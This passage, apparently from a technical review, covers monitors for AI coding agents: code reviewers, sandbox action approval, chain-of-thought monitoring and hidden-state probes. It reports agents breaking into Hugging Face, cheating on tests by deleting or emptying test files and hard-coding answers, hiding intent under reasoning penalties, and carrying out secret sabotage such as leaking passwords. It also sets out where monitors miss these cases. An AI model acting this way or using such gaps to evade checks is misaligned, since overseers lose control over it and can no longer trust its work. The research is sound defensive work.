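To measure recall, the team collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then checked how many the new reviewer found. It caught a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But the test couldn't include defects that neither the earlier reviewer nor anyone else had pointed out, so the result probably overstates recall on defects in general.

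Tests that start from a whole codebase are harder. Patel and colleagues cite two from 2026, Active-SWE and SWE-Sweep, in which agents had to find and repair bugs without a bug report. The best agents succeeded in 20.0% of cases on Active-SWE and 9.5% on SWE-Sweep. These scores understate detection, because an agent that finds a bug but fails to fix it gets no credit. RepoAudit, a 2025 system that only reports bugs, had a precision of 78% (40 of its 51 reports were correct), but precision doesn't measure how many bugs it missed. None of the three results includes both recall and precision.

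### Checking actions before they happen

An agent can also do damage without submitting any code, for example by deleting a folder or sending a file to an outside server. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a monitor for such actions. It works like this:

1. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in one folder and run local commands.
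2. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, it submits a request.
3. A separate agent, running on GPT-5.4, weighs the request against what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. It then approves or refuses.
4. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue. Repeated refusals end the session.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. False alarms take less of people's time here than in code review, because the agent deals with many of them itself.

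The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If every one of those user approvals was correct, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. The true rate may be lower, because people sometimes approve commands they don't understand.

Recall on synthetic cases was 90.3% for *overeager* actions, where the agent goes too far in pursuing the user's task, and 99.3% for three kinds of *prompt injection*, where text from an untrusted source gives the agent harmful instructions. When the team included other kinds of prompt injection, such as destructive deletions, recall on prompt injection fell to 90.2%. The reviewer had allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed, so part of the fall came from disagreement over labels.

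This monitor would not catch the loosened permission check, because the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox without submitting a request. A company that monitors actions this way still needs to review the code.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors the agents its own staff use. LLMBase reports that, as of March 2026, the monitor read entire conversations, including the agent's reasoning, outputs and calls to other programs. Two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated the alerts. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests of the system. None raised an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. That is mildly reassuring, but the alert count doesn't include any serious cases the monitor missed.

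The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, has four automated layers before the human response:

| Layer | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes that read the model's internal states |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | An automated investigation |

The check that needs the least compute runs first, as in the earlier example of a risk score followed by a model review. Only this first check reads the model's internal states, so even a company with full access to its models relies on output-based monitors for much of its monitoring.

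OpenAI looks for what the system misses by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having testers try to defeat it. The audits are important because the recorded incidents and simulated attacks include only problems that somebody has already seen or imagined.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they act. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists monitoring this reasoning and the agent's other steps among its precautions for developing and using Astra and similar models.

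An agent's reasoning can provide evidence of its intent that the code often doesn't. If the agent misread the permission function, the misreading may appear in its reasoning. If it wanted access to customer records, it may have written that down.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can also give an earlier warning, since the agent may write out a plan before acting on it. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor wasn't running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate after the break-in, when it already knew what to look for. A fair test would also count false alarms from ordinary work.

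Training is one of several reasons to doubt that this source of evidence will last. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model could detect cheating by reading another model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalized the second model for "bad thoughts", it mostly kept misbehaving and hid its intent. A company that trains its agent to avoid the monitor's alarms could end up with fewer alarms but no less misbehavior.

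Models are also gaining more control over what they write. OpenAI acknowledges this about Astra, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, though it considers the model much better at staying within its authorized limits. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

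A team can measure how much its monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning by running the monitor twice on the same cases, with and without that reasoning. Suppose recall is 85% with the reasoning and 50% without it, at the same false-positive rate. If the next coding model writes down less of its reasoning, the team should expect recall closer to 50%.

### Access, cost and shared mistakes

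The main practical advantage of an output-based monitor is that it can check a model without access to its internal states. A company that rents its coding agent can still read the code and record the agent's actions, though it may not get the full reasoning. These records also remain useful if the model becomes unavailable. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but they could study about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and done.

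Language-model reviewers also explain their alarms in words, so engineers have a specific claim to check. The explanation is useful if its claim about the code is true, even if it isn't the reason for the model's verdict.

Reading everything can be expensive. Some of those 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the investigators needed OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that money went to studying other evidence. Routine monitoring should cost much less per transcript than a forensic investigation, but it has to cover far more transcripts. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the investigators'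 warning that their reliance on AI could weaken their findings.

People then have to deal with the false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score without properly doing the task. The article puts false alarms at 3,000 for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If reward hacking were ten times rarer and the auditor were no better, precision would fall to about 6%.

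A language model's verdict can also vary. Trębacz's team could move its code reviewer between high recall and high precision by changing only the instructions, so a test result applies only to the model, instructions and amount of computation tested. Even with these fixed, the model may give different answers when it reads the same change twice. Suppose it flags a sabotaged change 70% of the time and an honest one 2% of the time. Running it three times and flagging the change if any run does would raise these rates to 97% and 6% if the runs were independent. Runs usually aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a function may misunderstand it every time. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when GPT-4 gave vulnerable functions and their repaired versions the same label.

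The mistakes that a reviewer shares with the author are harder to remove. Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. In the recall test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when the team reduced the reviewer's computation. Shared blind spots could explain this. If the model avoids the mistakes it recognizes while writing, the ones left in its code will tend to be those it can't recognize.

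But Codex and the human programmers may also have worked on different tasks, and the problems in Codex's code may have been harder for any reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, based on how often it raises problems that the code's authors act on. That measure can't show whether the problems in Codex's code were harder to find, because it leaves out any problem the reviewer never raises.

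Patel and colleagues found that popular sets of code-review instructions did not help agents avoid the later-discovered defects in Foresight-SWE, although other prompts helped some of the models. This is indirect evidence that telling a model to act as a reviewer may not be enough to make it notice what it missed as the author.

A company can test for shared mistakes by giving the same bad changes to its usual reviewer and to a model from another developer, with the same limit on false alarms for each. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100 bad changes. If only four of the misses are the same, using both would catch 96 instead of 80. If 15 are the same, using both would catch only 85.

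## Monitors that read the model's internal states

A language model computes millions of numbers for every function it writes, and these numbers never appear in the code. An internal-signal monitor uses some of them to estimate whether the code is faulty, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Most studies of probes for code test how well they predict whether the code works, not whether anyone sabotaged it. These studies have found a usable signal, but a probe that does well on one set of tasks can be no better than guessing on another.

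### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of *layers*, each of which updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for the last token of a function can therefore reflect the whole function. A token's list after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

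The 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, a model for writing code, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. For a function of 100 tokens, it computes 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which of these to use. Many researchers use the last token's hidden state, because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Others average the states of all the tokens in the code.

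A monitor can probe a different model from the one that wrote the code, because models also compute hidden states for text they read. A company that rents its coding agent could therefore probe a freely downloadable model as it reads the agent's code.

### Building a probe

The simplest probe needs only two averages:

1. Collect correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks, using tests to label them.
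2. Run each program through the model and save the hidden state at one layer and token position.
3. Average the states of the correct programs, and separately those of the incorrect ones.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is the direction in which the two groups differ.
5. Score a new program by how far its state, h, lies in that direction.

v = mean state of correct programs − mean state of incorrect programs

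score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

To calculate h · v, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two correct programs have the states (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two incorrect ones have the states (0, 4) and (2, 6), which average (1, 5). The difference between the averages is v = (4, −3), which has length √(4² + 3²) = 5. A new program with the state (4, 2) scores (4 × 4 − 3 × 2) / 5 = 2, and another with the state (2, 5) scores (4 × 2 − 3 × 5) / 5 = −1.4. The first program is more likely to be correct. The averages of the two groups score 2.8 and −2.2, so a cut-off halfway between them would be 0.3.

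Researchers repeat this for every layer and keep the layer that works best on a separate set of tasks. They don't need to know what any of the numbers represent. But v includes every average difference between the two groups, so if the incorrect programs tend to be longer, the probe will partly measure length.

A *logistic probe* uses the same formula as the payments team's defect predictor, but with z = w · h + b, so its inputs are hidden-state numbers instead of counts of lines and files. Fitting adjusts the weights w to the labels, so the probe can learn to ignore differences that don't help predict them, but it can also memorize the training programs. With 100 labeled programs and 4,096 weights, some set of weights will almost always classify every training program correctly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new tasks can show whether the probe learned anything.

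Some probes score every token and then combine the scores, which researchers call *pooling*. Suppose a probe scores the risk of each token in the agent's 500-token change to the customer database. Ten consecutive tokens loosen the permission check and score 4 each, while the other 490 score −1 each.

| Pooling method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (10 × 4 − 490) / 500 | −0.9 |
| Attention | Weighted mean, with learned weights; here the ten tokens count 50 times as much as the others | 1.5 |
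| Maximum | Highest score of any token | 4 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average of any ten tokens in a row | 4 |

The mean almost hides the edit, and the problem gets worse as the change gets longer.

### A signal that the model's answers don't show

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could recognize correct code better than the model's own confidence could. The study used four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. For each programming task, a model read four programs, one of them correct, and the highest-scoring program counted as its choice. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

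Their probe used principal component analysis instead of two averages. It took the difference between the states in each correct–incorrect pair and found the direction in which those differences varied most.

| Method of choosing | BigCodeBench (tasks that use software libraries) | HumanEval (short, self-contained tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to the code | 5–6% | 21–37% |
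| Confidence the model states when asked (better of two versions) | 25–41% | 7–41% |
| Probe fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The probe beat both kinds of confidence for all four models, but a score of 5% is far worse than guessing. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from other language models. The four models seem to have assigned higher probabilities to model-written code whether or not it worked, which would explain the low score. The probe could therefore have gained some of its advantage by recognizing the style of the reference solutions.

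A second experiment reduces this problem by having the probe rank ten solutions to each task, all written by the same model. On BigCodeBench, probes fitted on that benchmark ranked a working solution first less often than random choice did for all four models. On HumanEval, the probe did much better than random choice for Qwen (85% against 65%), much worse for OpenCoder (64% against 77%), and about the same for the other two. Probes fitted on synthetic tasks did better, beating random choice for three of the four models on each benchmark, except where the margins were tiny. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant. This experiment is closer than the first to how a code monitor would be used, because a monitor usually compares changes by the same agent.

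### Openia and AutoProbe

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes Openia, a probe that classifies each solution separately as correct or incorrect. It feeds the last token's state from the last layer into a small neural network. The team had five models write ten solutions to each task and used the benchmarks' tests to label them.

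Openia's accuracy was 73% to 79% when the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark. When it was trained on MBPP, a set of beginner tasks, and tested on HumanEval, its accuracy was 56% to 69%. For two of the five models, labeling every HumanEval solution correct would have been more accurate. The language model o4-mini, reading the same HumanEval solutions as text, got 93% to 97%.

Openia's accuracy was higher on tasks from real software projects, at 75% to 86%, but labeling every solution incorrect would have been about as accurate, because 75% to 88% of the solutions were wrong. Openia had a higher F1 score than that rule would have had, so it had some skill, though less than its accuracy suggests.

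Part of the drop between benchmarks may come from differences in prompt wording, because hidden states reflect the instructions as well as the code. In a preliminary test, training on a mixture of prompt formats raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. The best layer to read differed between models, although middle layers often did well.

*Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProbe, which learns which internal states to use. It takes the states at the first and last tokens of the model's answer and of the code within it, at regularly spaced layers, and learns a weight for each. This can help, as in an example where three models made the same mistake in nearly identical functions, checking for a sum of two squares when the task asked for a difference. Openia classified only one of the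 three as wrong. It used the last token of each answer, which came from the explanation after the code and was "correctly" in one case and "False" in the other two. AutoProbe classified all three as wrong.

AutoProbe's gain in predicting whether code worked was modest. On HumanEval, its accuracy was 63% to 71% across six models, and it was slightly worse than Openia for two of them. It did better on security, with 82% to 91% against Openia's 73% to 87%. But the security labels came from two static analyzers, Bandit and CodeQL, so the probe was learning to predict warnings that a team able to run those analyzers could get directly.

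A probe also depends on the model whose states it was trained on. Vu and colleagues trained AutoProbe on two models and tested it on a third, all with the same number of layers and hidden state size. Compared with a probe trained on the tested model itself, its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.52 on Code Llama, from 0.78 to 0.68 on Magicoder and from 0.73 to 0.66 on DeepSeek Coder. A company that probes its coding agent should therefore expect to need a new probe when it changes the agent's model. If it probes a separate model that reads the agent's code, it can keep that model and its probe, though the new agent's code may still differ from the code the probe was trained on.

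### The same signal, measured 576 ways

The probes in these studies depended on choices of layers, tokens and prompts. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) varied those choices systematically in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, using the same four models as the 2025 study and the same task of choosing among four programs.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
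| Method | Principal component analysis; difference of two averages |
| Token position | Last token; average over the response |
| Prompt in fitting | Task and code only; a request to consider correctness; an instruction to write correct or incorrect code |
| Prompt in testing | Task and code only; a request to consider correctness |
| Fitting data | Same benchmark; MBPP+, an extended MBPP; synthetic tasks written by a language model |
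| Test benchmark | BigCodeBench; HumanEval |
| Model | Mistral; Qwen; CodeLlama; OpenCoder |

The options combine into 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. The difference of averages was generally better than principal component analysis on both benchmarks. For the other choices, no option was consistently best. With the difference of averages and a plain prompt, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, against 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval the last token did better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64% for the average.

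The next table takes the better token position for each benchmark and changes only the fitting data:

| Tested on | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 71–77% | 36–41% (Mistral, CodeLlama, OpenCoder) | 16–28% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 55–79% (Mistral, Qwen, OpenCoder) | 60–71% |

Probes fitted on the synthetic tasks did about as well as guessing, or worse, on BigCodeBench. But two of the probes fitted on MBPP+ did better on HumanEval than probes fitted on HumanEval itself. Both datasets consist of short, self-contained functions, which may be why these probes transferred.

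Some other configurations transferred better to BigCodeBench. With a prompt about correctness, Mistral's probe scored 60% when fitted on MBPP+, close to the 65% it scored when fitted on BigCodeBench itself. The same configuration gave 42% for CodeLlama and 34% for OpenCoder. A team would need labeled cases from its own code to know which configuration to use.

The researchers also tested whether cleaner training pairs would help. A correct program and a failed attempt at the same task can differ in many ways besides the bug, such as their algorithm or variable names. So they made each incorrect program by changing one detail of a correct one, for example replacing `==` with `!=`, and kept only those that failed the tests.

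Averaged over models and settings, probes fitted on these BigCodeBench pairs were 83% accurate on new pairs of the same kind. When used to choose among BigCodeBench's four candidate programs, they scored 20%, compared with 57% for probes fitted on ordinary pairs. The gap was smaller on HumanEval, where they scored 48%, compared with 53% for probes fitted on ordinary pairs. Using BigCodeBench's own candidates to choose the layer raised the BigCodeBench score from 20% to 33%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the failure.

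Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognizing a damaged copy of a program is a different task from judging an independent attempt. The clean pairs also removed any difference in style between reference solutions and model-written code, so scores on the ordinary pairs may have been higher partly because of style. The score stayed at 19% when the team added faulty copies that a language model had rewritten, which is evidence against style as the whole explanation.

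Editing honest code to add sabotage produces pairs of programs that differ in only a few lines. These pairs are useful for testing a probe, but given this finding, a probe trained only on them could fail on sabotage that an agent writes from scratch.

### Comparison with cross-project prediction

A monitor's success depends heavily on the combination of training and test data, as in cross-project defect prediction, where a predictor trained on Firefox worked on Internet Explorer but not the other way round. On BigCodeBench, the source of the training data accounted for 75% of the variation in scores that Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to data, method and model, compared with only 18% on HumanEval.

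The probes' failures are worse in one respect, because adjusting the alarm threshold won't fix them. The Internet Explorer predictor may have ranked Firefox's code reasonably well and only needed a different threshold. Choosing the best of four programs requires no threshold, so a probe that does no better than guessing at this task has failed at ranking.

The comparison is weaker on causes. Software projects also differ in how thoroughly people test the code and record its bugs, while these benchmarks all use tests to define correct code. The probes failed even without those differences, which a company's real projects would add. However, the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the robustness study used only single-function tasks. Larger models might represent correctness more consistently, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

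Turhan's remedy of training on the nearest outside cases might help here too. The successful transfers from MBPP+ to HumanEval are consistent with that idea, though these studies didn't test it.

### What changed in production

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. They are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not faulty code, but they have to handle the variety and length of real inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on short requests failed on long ones. To make long test cases, the team combined requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless test cases averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

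| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Rolling attention-weighted mean | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over 900,000 tokens dilutes a 30-token request for an attack, which makes up 0.003% of the input. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but longer harmless inputs then have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, and these chances were independent, a 500-token input would cause a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token input 59% of the time. A rolling mean requires several neighboring tokens to score high together, so a single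 stray token is less likely to trigger it.

Training on long inputs worked too, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Long inputs are hard to avoid when monitoring coding agents, since some transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in ran to millions of tokens. A monitor's developers should therefore report recall and false alarms by input length, and include cases where the harmful step is a small part of a long session.

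When attacks changed in other ways, even the rolling probe that the team selected missed 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

The strongest practical argument for probes is that they need little compute. Gemini already computes the hidden states when it processes a request, so running the probe takes less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify the request. A company that has to run a second model just to get hidden states would save much less.

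Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone classified cases that scored above an upper cut-off or below a lower one, and the language model classified those in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower measured error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The language model can't correct the probe when a harmful input scores below the lower cut-off.

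## Output and internal signals compared on the same code

In three studies from 2026, researchers ran output-based and internal-signal monitors on the same cases, so the scores can be compared directly. One covers agents that cheat on tests, one covers functions with security weaknesses, and one covers agents that carry out a hidden task.

### Agents that cheat on tests

Suppose the agent working on the customer database loosens the permission check, and a test then fails. The agent could repair the check or delete the test. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to catch cheating such as deleting the test. They gave programming-contest problems to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, which had up to three turns to write a solution, see the test results and revise. In some runs, the model could also edit the test file. In the others, the tests were read-only, so it could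 cheat only in its solution, for example by printing the expected answers instead of computing them.

The team needed many examples of cheating, so they prompted the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 labeled most of the 173,561 runs, and a rule labeled the rest. A person who checked 305 of the labels agreed with 97% of them. The model cheated in about 20% of the 40,552 runs in the test set, which covered 315 problems that weren't in the training data.

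| Monitor | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | AUC, all | Recall at 1% false positives | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files take a shortcut | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 68% | 36 ms |
| Logistic regression on 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 75% | 1 ms |
| Best single probe on the states from writing the code | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 92% | 3 ms |
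| Three probes and the regression, added together | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 99% | 8 ms |

The team calculated the AUC separately for each problem and then averaged the results, so a monitor could not raise its score by identifying which problems lead to more cheating. The regression's features include how many test cases the agent removed and how many of the expected outputs appear in its solution. The probe scores every token and averages the eight highest scores.

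The regression and the probe differ by only 0.002 in AUC, which is less than the error that wrong labels could cause. They differ much more in recall. At 1% false positives, where each monitor wrongly flags about 330 honest runs, the regression misses about 2,000 of the 7,944 cheating runs, the probe about 640, and the combination about 60. The regression misses more runs partly because one cut-off has to serve both kinds of task. With a separate cut-off for the editable tests, its recall on them was 93%, compared with 71% for the probe.

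The two signals also miss different cases, which is why adding them helps. An edited test file is easy to spot by comparing it with the original, so the regression does best on those edits. Hard-coded answers vary more, and the probe is better at detecting them.

The prompted monitor recognized hard-coded answers almost perfectly but often accepted edited tests. It was a small model answering yes or no without reasoning, so its low score is weak evidence about the large models that companies now use as reviewers.

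The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. On the read-only problems, 93% of the cheating solutions included a comment that named the shortcut. A probe that reads the model's states while the model writes such a comment only needs to detect what the comment already states.

### Why failed attempts have to count

People who label cheating have to decide whether failed attempts count. Jiang and colleagues used one label for every attempt to cheat and another for successful cheating only, where the run passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

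On the problems with editable tests, seven detectors trained on all cheating attempts ranked attempts above honest runs, with AUCs of 0.946 to 0.998. The same detectors trained only on successful cheating had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650. Most were below 0.5, so these detectors usually gave attempted cheating a lower score than honest runs.

This happened because successful cheating was rare. The training data for these problems contained 11,003 attempts to cheat, of which 294 succeeded. The success label therefore put more than 10,700 cheating runs in the same class as honest ones. Many failed attempts also look very different from successful ones. In some, the model emptied the test file and wrote no solution. A detector trained to recognize successful cheating will rank such a run near the bottom.

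Two of the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on only 294 attempts chosen regardless of success, but 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on the 294 successes, so a shortage of bad examples doesn't explain the result. Removing the failed attempts from the honest class raised those last two scores to only 0.51 and 0.65, so the detectors also had trouble recognizing a kind of cheating they had never seen labeled as cheating. On read-only tests, where 79% of training attempts succeeded, the choice of label made much less difference.

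The team's first round of labels had a related fault. To save work, the team used an automatic screen that sent GPT-5.4 only the runs that had passed or changed the tests, and that skipped very short solutions. Later checks added 8,413 cheating runs that the screen had missed. One probe trained on the earlier labels had an AUC of 0.16 on runs with an emptied test file.

A company that trains a monitor on planted sabotage should therefore keep the failed attempts in its training data. When measuring recall, it still makes sense to count only planted flaws that do real harm, since those cases matter most. But if an agent loosens the permission check and a second safeguard blocks the access, the change should still be labeled bad in training, partly because a failed attempt is a useful warning that another might succeed.

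### A vulnerable function and its repair

Wiryadi compared output and internal signals from the same model. Five open-weight models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, reviewed Python functions they had not written. Wiryadi used a probe to score each model's internal states and also asked the model directly whether the function contained a vulnerability.

The training data were vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, covering four types of weakness. The main test used 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing one function. A monitor got a pair right if it gave the vulnerable version the higher score, so guessing would get about half the pairs right.

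| Reviewer model | Probe | Probability of "yes", best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 56% |

The last column compares the probability of "yes" for each version rather than the model's written answers, so it gives a score even when those answers are the same. The written answers were much less useful. Wiryadi reports how often the model gave both versions the same verdict as ranges that vary by model and prompt, and nearly all of them fall between 72% and 97% of pairs. The model correctly wrote "yes" for the vulnerable version and "no" for the repaired one in only 1% to 13% of all pairs. GPT-4 had the same problem on the paired functions in PrimeVul.

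Most of the probe's advantage over a written verdict comes from having a continuous score. When the prompted model also has one, the probe's lead shrinks to between 3 and 16 percentage points and is statistically significant for only one of the five models, DeepSeek. DeepSeek was also the model that most often failed to give a verdict. With 147 pairs, even the probe's 14-point lead on Devstral could be chance.

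A team can't use these percentages as detection rates either. In real use, the reviewer sees only one version of a function, without the repaired version to compare it with, and needs a cut-off that works across unrelated functions. Wiryadi says this is the main step still missing.

The probe should also have to beat a simpler rule that labels the shorter version in each pair vulnerable. Security repairs often add a check, so the vulnerable version may usually be shorter in both the training and test pairs. A probe could pick up that difference in length without responding to the vulnerability. The rule would take one line of code to test, but the study compares the probe only with prompting.

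### Agents with a hidden task

The third comparison is the closest to sabotage. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent does ordinary work and, in some runs, also has secret instructions to do something harmful. In one SHADE-Arena task, a user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a transfer of 5,000 to another account, labelled "resort fees". In BashArena, agents administer Linux computers, and the harmful tasks are giving a user unlimited administrator rights, disabling a firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords.

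The team didn't train its probes on sabotage. It trained them on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. The probes can detect sabotage because of how the team used them:

1. After each step, add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. Fill in the answer "No." and record the probe's score.
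3. Do the same with the answer "Yes."
4. Subtract the second score from the first. A high result means that the model's states look more like those of a lie when the answer is "No."

The text monitors were language models that read the user's request and everything the agent had done so far, then gave the latest step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They didn't see the agent's reasoning or its secret instructions.

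On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps in AUC are small, but the difference in recall was large at a 1% false-positive rate. The next table gives the results on BashArena for three open-weight agents. The probe is EFC, which combines states from six layers and summarizes how they vary across tokens.

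| Agent | AUC, Claude Haiku 5.5 | AUC, EFC probe | Recall, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recall, agent monitoring itself | Recall, EFC probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | none | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

Two monitors with almost the same AUC can still differ greatly in how many correct flags they raise when false alarms must be rare. For Qwen3.5-397B, the probe raises about 17,000 correct flags and Haiku about 8,100, each with about 280 false alarms.

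Those flags are on individual steps, not whole sessions. Once an agent takes its first harmful step, every later step in the session counts as a bad case, even if it is harmless. A monitor that flags 35% of these steps might still catch most harmful sessions, though perhaps only after the passwords have been stolen. False alarms also add up over a session. Honest BashArena sessions by Qwen3.5-397B averaged 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest session of that length would have a 54% chance of at least one.

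### How far to trust the probe's lead

Some of the comparison's conditions favored the probes. The agent had the secret instructions in its context, so its internal states could reflect them, while the text monitors had to infer the harmful task from the agent's actions. The probes weren't just detecting the instructions, because steps before the first harmful one counted as good cases even though the instructions were already in context. For Qwen3.5-397B, these steps made up more than half of the good cases on BashArena. But an agent that sabotages code for its own reasons would have no such instructions in its context.

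Another difference is that the probed transcript for Kimi K3, where the probe did best, kept the agent's earlier written reasoning, which no text monitor saw. This may have helped the probe, but in SHADE-Arena tests with the Nemotron-3 agents, keeping the reasoning didn't help much and made the smaller agents harder to monitor. A developer who can read its agent's reasoning should include it in the comparison.

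The choice of question also affected the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked about "a hidden side task" on BashArena because the more general question caused false alarms in long sessions. With the general question, every probe's AUC for Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra was lower by at least 0.03. EFC's AUC would then be about 0.95 for Qwen and 0.94 for Nemotron, below Haiku's in both cases. For Kimi K3, EFC did well with any of the questions.

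No single probe was best for all three agents, either. On SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false positive rate, EFC flagged 73% of the bad steps by Qwen3.5-397B and 65% of those by Kimi K3, but only 29% of those by Nemotron-3 Ultra. A simple linear probe flagged more of Nemotron-3 Ultra's bad steps (46%) but fewer of Kimi K3's (16%). A company would need labeled cases to choose a probe, as it would to choose among Yang's twelve rankings of code changes.

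Refusals make some text monitors look worse at detecting sabotage than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 16% of the steps by Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, mostly because of its provider's rules on cybersecurity content. It refused about half of the harmful steps and 5% of the good ones. The team treated a refusal as the highest suspicion score, so no cut-off could keep false positives to 1%, and Opus's recall at that rate was zero. The refusals would be an obstacle for a company using the same service, but the zero recall doesn't measure how well Opus can recognize sabotage.

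The ranking also changes with the false-alarm rate a team can accept. For Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena, Claude Haiku 5.5 had no usable cut-off at a 1% false-alarm rate, again because of refusals. At 5%, it flagged 89% of the bad steps, while the best probe flagged 79%.

The team chose every monitor's cut-off using the same test cases it used to measure recall. Since this applies to all the monitors, it doesn't explain the probes' lead, but these cut-offs may produce more than 1% false positives on new work.

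### Contrary results

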